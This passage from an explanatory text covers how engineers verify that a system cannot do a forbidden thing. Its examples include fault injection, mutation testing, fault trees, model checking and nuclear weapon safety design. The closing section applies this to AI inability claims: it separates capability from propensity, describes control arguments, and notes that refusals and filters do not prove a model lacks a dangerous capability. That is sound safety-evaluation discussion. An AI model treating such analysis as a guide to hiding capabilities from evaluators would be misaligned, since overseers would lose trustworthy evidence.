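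Testers also have to check for the forbidden behaviour itself, because software can misbehave without crashing. A reverser controller, for example, may open the reverser in cruise without a crash or an error message. Many robustness tests count only software crashes as failures. Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues, in *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems*, consider this inadequate for autonomous systems such as robots. They propose checking safety invariants, conditions that must hold at all times, and report that a large proportion of the bugs they found in mature systems would have stayed hidden without such checks. Most of those bugs caused physical safety violations.

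Testers can also look for near misses. If the lock releases during a test but the reverser stays shut because a valve happened to be closed, the requirement still holds, but engineers would want to know why the lock released. *JOTP-053* (2015), an American procedure for testing the electronics of munitions, includes a test of this kind. Testers let the supply voltage fall slowly and check that an armed unit that loses power does not go off. They also monitor voltages inside the unit for any sign that its safety system has failed.

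### Fault injection step by step

In the five tests, testers attack the controller from outside. With fault injection, they can also find out what happens when one of its own parts fails. Many critical systems contain mechanisms meant to detect such failures and limit their effects, but these are so rarely triggered in normal operation that testers would have to wait years for enough natural faults to judge them.

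In *Fault injection for dependability validation* (1990), Arlat, Aguera and colleagues proposed physically injecting faults into a prototype that combines hardware and software. Their scheme is called FARM, after its four parts: faults, activation of the system, readouts and measures. An experiment on the reverser controller would go as follows.

1. **Choose the faults.** The testers need a fault model, which describes the kinds of fault they will inject. A common one is the "stuck-at" fault, where a wire carries a permanent 0 or 1 whatever the circuit tries to send. Others are a bit that flips in memory and a message that gets lost. The model also says whether a fault is permanent, happens once or comes and goes.
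2. **Activate the system.** The controller has to be doing realistic work, because a fault in an idle part has no effect. The testers simulate a whole flight.
3. **Inject the fault.** At a random moment in the flight, a device forces one wire to 1.
4. **Observe.** The testers record the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. Did the fault cause an error, such as a wrong value in memory? Did the controller detect the error? Did the reverser stay shut?
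5. **Compute a measure.** After many repetitions with different faults, the testers calculate how often the controller coped.

The usual measure is fault coverage, the probability that the system handles a fault, given that the fault occurs:

C = P(the system handles the fault | a fault occurs)

Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, recommend drawing both the faults and the activities at random from those expected in operation, so that the estimate is not biased. They also stress that coverage alone does not tell anyone how dependable a system is. An engineer has to combine it with the rate at which faults occur. In the simplest case, where the main danger is that the system mishandles the first fault,

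rate of dangerous failures ≈ rate of faults × (1 − C).

Suppose faults that could open the reverser occur once in 100,000 flight hours, and the target is at most one deployment in a billion hours. The controller may then mishandle at most one such fault in 10,000, so it needs 99.99% coverage. By the 3/n bound, testers could support this figure with 95% confidence if they injected 30,000 faults and the controller handled every one. At five minutes each, that would take about 100 days. Without fault injection, the same bound would require three billion hours of operation.

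Fault injection saves time because testers don't have to wait for faults to happen. But they have to know how often faults happen in real aircraft and assume that the injected faults are a fair sample of the real ones.

### The Delta-4 campaign

Arlat and colleagues ran a large test campaign on Delta-4, a European project to build a network of computers that would keep working when one of them failed. The test network had four nodes, each with a main computer and a controller that connected it to the network. A controller that developed a fault was supposed to detect it and remove its own node from the network, and the other three nodes were supposed to carry on undisturbed. The design therefore included the requirement that a faulty node shall not bring down healthy ones.

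The researchers built a device that forced chip pins to 0 or 1. They used it on 86 chips on one node's network controller while the nodes exchanged two types of traffic, injecting mostly intermittent faults on up to three pins at a time. They ran almost 20,000 experiments of about five minutes each, or more than two months of continuous testing. Current sensors at the injection points showed whether a fault had any effect, and in a typical series 93% did. The researchers left the rest out when estimating coverage, because a fault without an effect does not test the protective mechanisms.

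Early versions did badly. With the first combination of hardware and software reported, the network handled only 85% of the faults that took effect, and with improved software 90%. The researchers then tested a controller with two copies of its circuits that checked each other. Out of 4,019 faults that took effect, the network failed to handle 18. The estimated coverage is therefore

C = 4,001/4,019 ≈ 99.55%.

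For a rough 95% confidence interval, one first calculates the standard error, which indicates how much the estimate would vary between campaigns of the same size:

√(C × (1 − C)/n) = √(0.9955 × 0.0045/4,019) ≈ 0.105 percentage points.

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 99.35% to 99.76%. Arlat and colleagues give slightly different limits of 99.34% and 99.70%.

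Their percentages also show that the faulty node took one healthy node down with it in 13 of the 18 cases, and all three in the other five. Such cases had been more common in the earlier versions, and the researchers had to add them to their mathematical model. They calculated that a network using the best version would run between 500 and 2,000 times as long before its first failure as a single node would, depending on whether it could survive the loss of two nodes at once. An uncertainty of less than half a percentage point in the coverage widened this range to between 400 and 4,000.

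The campaign was useful even apart from these estimates, because the failures helped programmers to debug the network software.

Research published by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, also used fault injection, to estimate coverage for the digital control systems of power plants. For cars, the international standard ISO 26262 lists fault injection among its methods for testing hardware, software and the complete system. It sorts safety requirements into four levels, from A to D, with D for the most dangerous failures. It mostly recommends fault injection at the lower levels and highly recommends it at level D, where a manufacturer that does something else has to explain why. The standard does not set a level of coverage that every such test must show.

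### Planting faults to test the tests

Engineers can also plant faults to find out how good their tests are. In fault seeding, somebody secretly adds known faults to a program and the testers look for faults as usual. Suppose the testers find 16 of 20 planted faults, along with 8 real ones. They have found 80% of the planted faults, and if they have also found 80% of the real ones, there were 10 real faults and two remain.

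Mutation testing automates a similar idea. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as a plus sign in place of a minus sign. It then runs the tests on every copy, called a mutant. If at least one test gives a different result than it did on the original program, the tests have "killed" the mutant. The mutation score is the proportion of mutants that the tests kill.

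For example, the reverser controller's program opens the reverser if the aircraft is on the ground and the crew has selected reverse thrust. The table shows how the correct program and four mutants behave in each possible situation.

| Program opens the reverser if | Ground, selected | Air, not selected | Air, selected | Ground, not selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ground and selected (correct) | open | shut | shut | shut |
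| ground or selected | open | shut | open | open |
| selected | open | shut | open | shut |
| ground | open | shut | shut | open |
| never | shut | shut | shut | shut |

A tester who thinks only of ordinary flights might try the situations in the first two columns, where the crew selects reverse thrust on the ground and does not select it in the air. These two tests kill only the mutant that never opens the reverser, so the score is one in four. The first two mutants survive because they open the reverser in flight only when the crew selects reverse thrust. A third test, in which the crew does so, kills them both. The fourth test, on the ground with no command, kills the last mutant, which opens the reverser anyway.

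Mutation scores can make tests look worse than they are, because some mutants never behave differently from the original program. If a program counts in whole numbers, for example, "more than 9" and "at least 10" mean the same thing, so no test can detect a mutant that replaces one with the other. Someone has to identify such mutants and exclude them from the score.

### Whether injected faults resemble real ones

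A high coverage or mutation score may mean only that a system, or its tests, can handle the faults somebody chose to plant. Real faults may be different. Programmers often make larger mistakes than a wrong sign, such as forgetting a case or misunderstanding what the aircraft will do. If real faults are harder to find than planted ones, the seeding calculation above is too optimistic, and far more than two faults may remain.

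How testers inject faults can also change the result. *Comparison of Physical and Software-Implemented Fault Injection Techniques* (Arlat, Crouzet and colleagues, 2003) describes experiments with four techniques on one prototype system, MARS. Its nodes were supposed to be "fail-silent". A node that failed could stop sending messages, or send ones that other nodes would recognise as wrong, but it must not send a plausible message with false content. The researchers gave a faulty node and a healthy one the same task, controlling a simulated ball on a tilting plate, and a third node compared their messages.

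In one set of experiments, researchers exposed a chip to heavy ions from radioactive californium, which flip bits inside it. When the chip was the node's main processor, between 0.5% and 2.4% of the errors led to a plausible false message, depending on which protective mechanisms were switched on. When the researchers instead forced the pins of chips to 0 or 1, they saw only three such messages in 3,266 error reports, or less than 0.1%. Electromagnetic interference was easy to apply, but its results were hard to reproduce because slight changes in voltage could alter them significantly. Testing only by forcing pins would have made the nodes look much safer than testing only with californium.

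In the ion tests, the most protected version of the node ran each task twice and compared the answers. This should have caught every temporary fault, but 0.5% of the errors still got through. The researchers suspected that the ions had caused a kind of short circuit that lasted long enough to spoil both answers in the same way. When they added a third run with a known correct answer, the false messages stopped. This supported the explanation but didn't prove it, because the extra run had also changed the software.

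Arlat and colleagues partly answer the objection by suggesting that testers compare the errors that faults cause, instead of the faults themselves. An ion strike is very different from a worn-out transistor, but if both turn the same 0 into a 1, the effect on the rest of the system is the same. An injected fault can therefore be a good substitute for a real one even if it looks nothing like it. If two techniques cause similar errors, testers can use whichever is more convenient; otherwise they should use both. The most convincing evidence would come from comparing injected faults directly with real ones. Earlier studies of this kind found that some techniques matched some real faults rather well, but it is often difficult to collect enough data on real faults.

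This reply works best for hardware that wears out or suffers radiation, because engineers know a lot about how such parts fail. It is weaker for design mistakes. Testers can use software-based injection to reproduce some types of mistake that programmers have made before, but if everyone on a project wrongly believes that a situation cannot arise, nobody will inject a fault that depends on it. Measured coverage can therefore be a reasonable estimate for random hardware faults, but for design faults it is safer to treat a good result as only weak reassurance and a poor one as a warning.

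### NASA's rule that safety-critical software needs a test

NASA's rule SWE-192 requires project managers to verify hazard-related software requirements by test, and its guidance allows no other method of proof for safety-critical software. At first sight, this conflicts with Torabi Dashti and Basin's result that no test can verify a non-trivial prohibition.

The conflict is smaller than it seems, because the stated purpose of NASA's rule is to make sure that safety features are reliable and work as planned. Testers check each control, inhibit (a barrier that somebody has to remove before a hazardous function can operate) and other protective measure from the safety analysis. They also check that the software detects and recovers from faults, including several hardware failures at once, and that it can bring the system into a safe state.

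For the reverser, a tester would therefore check that the controller can reject a command to open in flight, and that the lock can hold when the valve fails. A test can show that the controller is able to reject the command or, if the reverser opens, that it is unable to in that particular situation. But a test cannot show that the controller will reject the command in every situation, which is what the prohibition requires.

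The rule makes good sense as a minimum. An engineer may have an excellent argument on paper that the lock will hold, but a wrongly connected wire can defeat the lock, and a test may reveal the wire. Nobody should rely on a safety feature that no one has seen work. But a project that treats the test as sufficient for a "shall not" requirement claims more than any test can show. The guidance itself acknowledges that testers can test everything only in the most trivial systems, and calls for them to "aggressively explore the potential for a hazard".

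NASA also wants the tests to execute 100% of the safety-critical code. Unlike fault coverage, this code coverage measures how much of the program the tests have run. It is particularly useful for prohibitions. If tests written for every requirement never run some lines, one possible reason is that no requirement calls for those lines. Nobody may know what such code does, so it is an obvious place to look for forbidden behaviour.

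Tests can achieve full code coverage and still miss many faults, as NASA explains. The requirements may be wrong, or the compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, may introduce errors. Running a line once also does not show that it works with other inputs. In the reverser example, the first two tests make the program open the reverser once and keep it shut once. They are enough to run every line of a simple program, but they missed three of the four mutants. Testers may also be unable to reach some lines safely, such as those that respond to radiation damage.

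### What a null result is worth

If the reverser has stayed shut through every test, testers should first check whether the tests could have produced a different result. An injected fault that had no effect is not evidence that the controller can handle faults. A fault may also have left a wrong value in memory that would have caused trouble after the testers stopped watching. In the Delta-4 experiments, some errors went undetected but seemed to do no harm. Arlat and colleagues point out that a cautious engineer could count these as failures.

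As a simple safeguard, testers can repeat some tests on a version they know to be unsafe. For example, they could remove the check for "ground" from the software on the rig and pull the lever in simulated flight. If the equipment still records no deployment, something is wrong with the test, and the earlier clean results are very weak evidence of safety.

Mutation testing and fault seeding can then help to put a number on the result. Imagine that, before testing, engineers think there is a 10% chance that the controller has a fault which could open the reverser in flight. They estimate from planted faults that their tests would find such a fault 80% of the time. If the tests find nothing, Bayes' rule reduces the probability to

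(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 2.2%.

If the tests would catch only 30% of real faults, because these are harder to find than planted ones, the same results from the same tests lower the probability only to about 7%.

Repairs make test results harder to interpret. If a test opens the thrust reverser and the programmers repair the software, the software will probably pass that test the next time. But because the programmers now know the test, they may have removed only the symptom it revealed. New tests they have not seen give a better idea of whether the repair worked.

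Adding tests helps to the extent that they cover new conditions. Ten thousand more runs with the same sensor failure will mostly confirm what the first thousand showed. If there is a 10% probability of a fault that opens the reverser only in a situation none of the tests reproduces, the tests cannot find it, and its probability is still 10% after they all pass.

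## Analysis and design: arguing that a behaviour is excluded

Analysis can support a prohibition in the way that algebra proves two even numbers never add up to an odd one. Trying pairs could not prove this, because there are always more to try, but 2a + 2b = 2(a + b) for all integers a and b. Similarly, engineers who have the drawings and source code of a thrust reverser can build a model of it and reason about every state the model can reach, including states that no test has reproduced. Torabi Dashti and Basin's proof that tests cannot verify a prohibition does not rule this out, because it concerns testers who cannot look inside the system.

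The model may be a circuit diagram, a set of equations or the program itself. What engineers prove about the model holds for the aircraft only if the model is accurate.

### Fault trees

An analyst draws a fault tree by putting the forbidden event at the top, its possible direct causes below it, and the possible causes of each of those below them, down to basic failures such as a broken wire. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur to produce the event above them, and an OR gate joins causes that can each produce it alone.

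Take a simplified reverser that a hydraulic valve opens and a mechanical lock holds shut. A single sensor tells both of them whether the aircraft is on the ground. The crew has pulled the lever in flight by mistake, so the reverser will deploy if the valve opens and the lock releases. The valve opens if it jams (J), if its wire short-circuits (V) or if the sensor wrongly reports "ground" (S). The lock releases if it breaks (B), if its own wire short-circuits (L) or, again, if the sensor is wrong (S). In short,

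deployment = (J or V or S) and (B or L or S).

Multiplying this out gives nine combinations, but some include unnecessary failures. For example, "J and S" is redundant because S alone causes the event. The five that remain are S alone, J with B, J with L, V with B, and V with L. Engineers call these minimal cut sets, meaning sets of failures that cause the event and include no unnecessary ones.

The result reveals a weakness in this design, since one wrong sensor defeats both the valve and the lock. The American rule is that no single failure may cause a catastrophic one, which an analyst can check by looking for cut sets with only one member. If the lock gets its own sensor, nine cut sets remain, all pairs. Suppose each basic failure has a probability of one in 10,000 per flight and the failures are independent. The first design then deploys about once in 10,000 such flights, almost always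 because of the sensor, and the second about nine times in 100 million.

### Sneak circuits

A fault tree that lists only failures misses cases where every part works as designed and the forbidden event happens anyway. Analysts look for these cases with sneak circuit analysis. They trace every route by which current could reach a component, including unintended ones, and work out which switch positions would let it flow.

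For instance, designers might want a cockpit lamp to light when the crew pulls the reverser lever, and also when the lock receives power to release. They run a wire to the lamp from each circuit. Because the two wires meet at the lamp, current from the lever can flow back along the other wire to the lock. If the crew pulls the lever in flight, the lock releases, although the sensor correctly reports "air" and nothing has broken. A diode, which lets current pass in only one direction, would block this path. Testing might never reveal the problem if nobody thought to pull the lever in simulated flight.

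Software can create similar paths. NASA's *Software Safety Analysis* guidance warns that a script, or stored sequence of commands, can remove every barrier against a hazard in one action. In its example, a spacecraft's solar panels must stay folded during launch, and two electronic switches keep power from the motor that unfolds them. The analyst lists every command that closes either switch, then searches for every script that issues one of those commands, including scripts for emergencies, ground tests and changes of flight mode.

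In the example, one test command closes both switches at once. The analyst accepts this because neither the onboard scripts nor the controllers' command database contains the command. When the designers later add two more hazardous commands, someone has to search the scripts again.

### Static analysis and model checking

Static analysis examines a program without running it. A tool can work out the range of values each variable could take, rather than trying one input at a time. The earlier program divides by the wheel speed minus 70. If the speed lies between 0 and 200, the divisor lies between −70 and 130. That range includes zero, so the tool issues a warning without anyone having to guess the speed that causes the failure.

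If the programmer then adds a check that skips the division at 70 knots, a simple tool will still issue the warning, because it records only the lowest and highest values. Tools of this kind produce some false alarms so that they don't miss real errors. Other tools report only likely errors, so a clean result from them does not show that the program is free of errors. According to *The Use of Formal Methods*, mature techniques can rule out run-time errors such as dividing by zero or storing a number too large for its register. But a program without these errors can still open a reverser in flight.

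Model checking deals with that kind of requirement. A computer program, the model checker, starts from the system's initial state and lists every state that one step could lead to, then every state that a further step could lead to, until it finds no new ones. Suppose a model of the reverser records four facts: whether the aircraft is on the ground, what the controller's memory has stored about this, whether the lever is pulled, and whether the reverser is open. Each has two possible values, so there are 16 states. Any of these steps can happen at any time:

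- The aircraft takes off or lands.
- The memory copies the current sensor reading.
- The crew moves the lever.
- The controller opens the reverser if the memory contains "ground" and the lever is pulled, and otherwise shuts it.

The checker starts with the aircraft on the ground and the reverser shut. It reaches the forbidden state in three steps: the aircraft takes off, the crew pulls the lever, and the controller acts on the old "ground" reading before the memory updates. Engineers can remove the memory and let the controller read the sensor directly, which leaves eight states. The checker then finds that the crew can open the reverser on the runway and take off with it open. If the engineers add a device that prevents this, the search ends after reaching six states, and the other two are exactly those with the reverser open in the air.

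This proves that no sequence of events in the model, however long, leads to deployment in flight. The proof depends on the engineers' modelling assumption that the sensor is always right. If they allow for a faulty sensor, the checker will reach the forbidden state again.

Larger models quickly become difficult to check because each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states. With 300 such facts, there are more states than atoms in the observable universe. Model checkers reduce the work partly by processing large sets of states together. Engineers also leave details out of the model, which risks omitting one that affects the result.

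### From a hazard to conditions on the code

Fault trees have trouble with timing because AND and OR gates do not specify the order of events or the time between them. *Safety Verification Conditions for Software-Intensive Critical Systems* (Wong, 1998) proposes a method for hazards that depend on timing. The method turns a hazard into safety verification conditions, which are conditions on the system and its surroundings that together exclude the hazard.

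Wong's example is an imaginary chemical factory where operators watch the temperatures of reactor vessels on a screen. The hazard is that the screen displays an invalid temperature, which could lead to a fire or explosion. An ordinary requirement is that the system update the screen within 200 milliseconds of receiving a new reading. But a system could meet this requirement and still leave an old reading on the screen after the sensors stopped reporting, or change the temperature shown for the wrong vessel as well as the right one. A blank field marked "unavailable" is safe, assuming it doesn't mislead operators and they can get the temperature another way.

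In this method, the analyst assumes the hazard has occurred and works backwards to a contradiction. To illustrate Wong's argument with numbers, suppose a reading is too old after ten seconds. The hazard is then that the screen displays 80 degrees when the vessel has not been near 80 in the last ten seconds.

1. If the screen displays 80, the system must have set it to 80 at some earlier time, and that was the latest change.
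2. If the system set it to 80, a report of 80 must have arrived no more than 0.2 seconds before.
3. If a report of 80 arrived, the vessel must really have been near 80 no more than two seconds before that.
4. The vessel was last near 80 more than ten seconds ago, so the latest report of 80 is more than eight seconds old.
5. The system must replace 80 with "unavailable" or another value before the latest report of 80 is more than seven seconds old. It must therefore have done so already, which contradicts step 1.

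The first three steps and the last each contain a condition to verify. Another condition is that two seconds for the sensors plus seven for the display must be less than ten. Wong points out that some conditions, unlike ordinary requirements, specify what must have happened if a temperature is on the screen, rather than what must appear when a reading arrives. A screen that never displayed anything would satisfy them, as one would expect of a prohibition.

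The proof also requires that the system not blank the field until at least 0.2 seconds after the report. Otherwise the field could go blank first, and the delayed 80 could appear afterward and stay. In an earlier version, Wong's last condition allowed an old temperature to stay on the screen if the system received new readings but failed to display them. Three outside reviewers missed the errors in that version. Wong suggests checking the argument with a theorem prover, a program that verifies each logical step, but had not yet done so.

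Engineers then translate the conditions into more detailed ones, first for each component and finally for the source code. At that level, a condition might specify what must be true before and after a procedure runs. Tools can turn such conditions into logical formulas, which a person or another program has to prove. Wong left applying the method to large systems for future work. According to *The Use of Formal Methods*, automated proof that source code fulfils its design is now ready for routine industrial use.

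### Must-not-work functions and inhibits

Engineers can also change the design to make it easier to argue that the prohibited behaviour is excluded. For example, they can replace the requirement "the reverser shall not deploy in flight" with features they can inspect and test individually, plus an argument that these features together prevent deployment.

NASA starts by dividing the functions in a hazard report into must-work and must-not-work functions. Unfolding the solar panels is a must-work function if the hazard is that the software fails to unfold them, and a must-not-work function if the hazard is that it unfolds them at the wrong time. The same function is often both, as with a thrust reverser. For each must-not-work function, the analyst identifies the inhibits and the commands that remove them.

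In another of NASA's examples, a crewed spacecraft must not release its parachutes too early. Small explosive charges release them, and three inhibits keep electricity from the charges: a power supply that is normally off, and a switch on each side of the firing circuit. An "arm" command closes one switch and a "fire" command closes the other. The two commands have different bit patterns, so one is unlikely to be corrupted into the other, and the software accepts "fire" only within five seconds of "arm". Once the power is on, two wrong commands could release the parachutes early, so the design limits power to the last 30 seconds before a planned firing.

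The five-second rule checks the order of commands. An interlock instead prevents an action while an unsafe condition holds, such as by keeping a wind tunnel from starting while its access door is open. In SWE-134, NASA adds that no single software event or action may start a hazard, and that an operator must take at least two independent actions to override the software. The software must also be able to put the system into a safe state, in which the inhibits are in place and every hazardous device is in a harmless position.

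The number of inhibits needed depends on how severe the harm would be. In a 2004 guidebook, NASA calls for two independent controls when a hazard is critical and three when it is catastrophic, so that one control remains after two have failed. Its later standard for crewed spacecraft is more flexible, requiring tolerance of at least one failure for catastrophic events and leaving the exact level to analysis of the design.

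A safe state for one hazard can create another. In an example from NASA's guidebook, software that detects a fire in a crew cabin may stop the oxygen supply. NASA considers this acceptable because the crew would have an hour and a half to put on suits and restore the flow by hand. The guidebook also says that shutting a computer down is not always the safest option, since the computer may be the only means of watching for other dangers.

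### Three inhibits and their shared failures

Suppose the thrust reverser has three inhibits: a valve that keeps hydraulic pressure away from it, a second valve that directs the pressure, and a lock. Each fails once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion when something wrongly tries to open the reverser in flight. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with a probability of

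0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = one in a billion.

Testers could never measure such a figure directly, but 3,000 demands without a failure are enough to support the figure for one inhibit with 95% confidence.

The multiplication is valid only if the failures have nothing to do with one another. A common-cause failure is one event that defeats several barriers, such as a fire that burns through all their wires or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on each. A simple way to include it is to assume that a fraction β of each inhibit's failures disables all three at once. If each fails with probability p,

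P(all three fail) ≈ β × p + ((1 − β) × p)³.

With β at 1%, the first term is 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. The second is still about one in a billion, too small to affect the total.

| Share of failures that disable all three | Probability that all three fail on a demand |
|---|---|
| none | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
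| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

A 1% share therefore makes the result 10,000 times worse. A fourth inhibit with the same weakness would hardly help, because it would reduce only the second term. Reducing the number of demands would help more. If something tries to open the reverser once in 10,000 flight hours, a probability of one in 100,000 per demand means one deployment in a billion hours, which is the limit in the FAA's guidance.

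Extra inhibits also make a thrust reverser less likely to open on landing. If each one fails to release once in 1,000 landings, a reverser with three will fail to open on about three landings in 1,000.

### Nuclear weapons that must not detonate by accident

Nuclear weapons pose the same problem in an extreme form. A weapon must detonate when its owner intends and never otherwise, even in a plane crash or a fire. Early American weapons had a removable core of nuclear material, which crews kept separate until shortly before use. While the core was out, no accident could cause a nuclear explosion. Some AI developers hope to make models safe in a similar way, by removing dangerous knowledge from them. From the late 1950s, weapon designers sealed the core inside the weapon, so safety depended on switches and other devices.

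In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and its two nuclear bombs fell. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* recounts that one bomb had four safety mechanisms, and the break-up and fall damaged or activated three of them. Only a low-voltage switch kept the firing signal from the explosives. Engineers had already found such switches in the wrong position on other weapons, because of shorted wires or human error. Because one accident could defeat several mechanisms at once, multiplying their four small failure probabilities before the flight would have given a misleadingly small number.

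In 1968 Carl Walske, a senior official for nuclear weapons at the Pentagon, set numerical criteria that are essentially still in force. Before a weapon receives the signal that prepares it for arming, the probability that malfunctioning components cause a nuclear detonation must not exceed

- one in a billion per weapon lifetime in normal environments, such as storage and transport;
- one in a million per accident or exposure in abnormal environments, such as crashes, fires and lightning.

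The record of accidents could not show whether weapons met these criteria. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents, none of which involved a nuclear detonation. Even if every accident had been a fair test of a complete weapon, the 3/n bound would be about 9%, or about 90,000 times the limit for accidents. A safety group at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the safety of the complete weapon, concluded that there had been too few accidents for meaningful statistics and that the possible accidents were too numerous to foresee.

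The group therefore studied how components behaved in abnormal conditions. Fire melted circuit boards and created new connections, wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and an impact could force switches shut. Weaver reports that even the safety engineers found the results shocking. They developed a new approach based on three principles:

- **Isolation:** barriers keep energy that could cause a detonation away from the parts that need it.
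- **Incompatibility:** the signal that lets energy through is unlike anything an accident would produce. For example, designers avoid 440-volt three-phase current because it is a common commercial supply.
- **Inoperability:** parts that are essential for a detonation fail permanently before the barriers do.

The principles depend on one another. The barriers must have an opening, or the weapon could never work. A "stronglink", a switch built to survive severe conditions, blocks this opening and responds only to the special signal. A very hot fire could eventually destroy the stronglink, so the designers add a "weaklink" that the fire will destroy first. Once the weaklink is destroyed, it no longer matters if the barrier fails. Wolfgang compares the weaklink to the small tube in a fire sprinkler, which must melt long before the steel head does.

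Designers also use two independent safety subsystems, each with a failure probability of at most one in 1,000, to reach a combined probability of one in a million. According to Wolfgang, verifying one in a million for a single subsystem would require testing far more parts than anyone would ever build for the weapons. Testing can support one in 1,000, but multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the subsystems fail independently. If 1% of each subsystem's failures also disabled the other, the combined probability would be about one in 90,000, eleven times the one-in-a-million limit.

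As Weaver notes, engineers now claim probabilities such as one in a million without underground nuclear tests and with only limited other testing. These claims depend far more on design and physics than on the number of trials. Safety improvements also met resistance, as when the US Army objected in the late 1950s to an additional safety switch on missile warheads because it might stop a warhead from working when needed.

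### Whether the model matches the system

All these arguments are about a model, and the real system may differ from it. *The Use of Formal Methods* lists ways this can happen even after a correct proof: developers may have changed the design since the proof, the compiler may mistranslate the source code, or someone may have altered the processor's own instructions. The system's surroundings can change too. Wong cites the Ariane 5 rocket, whose developers reused older software without re-examining its assumptions about the flight, at a direct cost of about $370 million. The developers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, replaced hardware interlocks with software without adequately considering the effect on safety, and patients received massive overdoses.

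Engineers can answer part of this objection by separately comparing the requirements with the design, the design with the source code, and the source code with the instructions the processor runs. NASA's analysts also compare their analysis with the final wiring list and configuration files before a flight. Fault injection can reveal whether real hardware fails as the model predicts. The proof remains valid even if the model allows some behaviour the real system doesn't have, as long as it includes all the behaviour the system does have and the forbidden event is still impossible.

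Still, deciding whether a model matches the real world always rests partly on judgement. A NASA technical bulletin accepts that software reflects a model of real-world events that nobody can fully prove, and recommends tests with real sensors and unexpected situations to find what the model lacks. A proof narrows the question of whether a behaviour could ever happen to whether a list of assumptions holds, which is a large gain if someone then checks them.

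### Whether the barriers are independent

Two devices that look separate on a diagram may share a power supply, a sensor or a maintenance crew. In one of NASA's worked examples, a rocket has three wires that detect when its nose cone has separated, and the hazard report lists them as independent. An analyst traces the wires and finds that two pass through the same converter, which a single electrical fault could disable. Software makes this worse, because designers often run the same program on several computers, so any mistake in the program is in every copy.

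Careful design can remove many of these links. A mechanical lock and a computer are less likely to fail for the same reason than two identical computers, and engineers can route their wires through different parts of the aircraft. In a tutorial on nuclear weapon safety, Brewer calls for several layers of safety features whose failures have independent causes. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* describes two defences against mistakes in shared software: avoiding faults through rigorous development and tolerating those that remain. People can also share blind spots, and Sandia National Laboratories uses assessors whose funding and managers are separate from the designers'.

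None of this gives a measured value for β. To justify a failure probability of one in a billion for the three inhibits, an engineer would have to argue that only about one failure in a million is shared, and no realistic amount of testing could confirm that. An estimate that includes a plausible share of common failures is higher but easier to defend. It also helps engineers decide where to spend money, since finding one shared cause may be worth more than adding another barrier.

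### Whether the hazard list is complete

An analyst can exclude only what somebody has thought of. In December 1964, a bomber carrying five nuclear weapons had an accident on an icy runway and caught fire. According to Wolfgang, the weapons were exposed to extreme cold and then intense heat, a combination their designers had not anticipated. Planning only for the worst imaginable accident does not solve this problem, because the most severe environment is not necessarily the most hazardous, according to a Sandia presentation on weapon safety. For example, a crash that destroys a device completely may be safer than one that leaves it half working.

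*The Use of Formal Methods* proposes a more modest goal, relative completeness, which means that the requirements should exclude every dangerous behaviour their own vocabulary can express. If the requirements mention a door and a bolting horse, the engineers must also decide whether to shut the door before the horse bolts. They will not discover that the lubricant on the hinges is poisonous, because nothing in the vocabulary refers to it. Wong recommends a procedure that lets anyone on a project report a new safety concern at any time, so that the list of concerns can grow.

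Another response is to rely less on the list. The 1964 accident helped persuade weapon designers to stop designing for particular environments and look for principles that would hold in any of them. A weaklink that fails before the barriers do will work in a fire whether it started on a runway or in a missile silo. The designers still need to know every kind of energy that could set off the explosives, and how the materials behave when they burn. But that list is much shorter than a list of all possible accidents, and they have good reasons from physics to think it is complete.

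## What it means to claim that a model cannot do something

Engineers can argue that a thrust reverser will stay shut in flight because they know which valves and locks would have to fail before it could open. AI developers lack comparable knowledge of their models because they do not build a model's capabilities one by one, as Barnett and Thiergart point out in *Declare and Justify* (2024). Their evidence for an inability claim, the claim that a model lacks a given dangerous capability, is therefore mainly that the model failed when they tested it.

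### Capability, propensity and behaviour

A chatbot that refuses once to write a computer virus has shown a behaviour. If it nearly always refuses, it has a propensity, or behavioural tendency, to refuse. Whether it could write the virus is a separate question of capability. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, define a capability roughly as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, unless conditions were unfavourable. A model may therefore be able to guide somebody through developing a bioweapon and still decline to do so.

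This distinction separates three safety arguments that Goemans and colleagues describe. An inability argument holds that the model could not do the harmful thing even without safeguards. A control argument holds that the model could not do it with the existing safeguards in place. A trustworthiness argument, the only one about propensity, holds that the model could do it but consistently won't. Goemans and colleagues chose the inability argument for their template because it is the simplest and best understood. The AI Security Institute considers inability the implicit argument whenever somebody uses capability evaluations to show that a system is safe.

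"If it tried" is an odd phrase to apply to a program, but Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, give it a meaning that doesn't depend on whether models have intentions. They use the example of a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries and who doesn't lose that ability if he fails in a badly lit room. For a language model, the lighting corresponds to background conditions such as the wording of the prompt and the method of choosing each next word. They count only the trained core as the model and treat everything around it as background.

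Their definition, simplified, is that a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at X. An evaluator can test whether an output was an attempt by varying the input. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" If it was adding, the answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model instructed to answer 57 to everything gets the sum right but fails this check.

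Under this definition, a refusal is not evidence of inability, because the model has not attempted the task. The evaluator has to look for conditions in which it does. A content filter does not remove the model's general ability either. Even if the filter blocked every dangerous answer, the model would lack the ability only when deployed with that filter.

Harding and Sharadin's definition is too strict for dangerous capabilities in one respect, because it does not count success that comes from memory. By this definition, Kevin cannot detect forgeries in general if he has merely memorised which vases are fake, but an auctioneer who sells only those vases could still employ him. Similarly, a criminal who obtains a working attack program does not care whether the model composed it or recalled it. Harding and Sharadin also normally require reliable success, but they accept that for some harmful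 capabilities, success in a single situation may be cause for concern.

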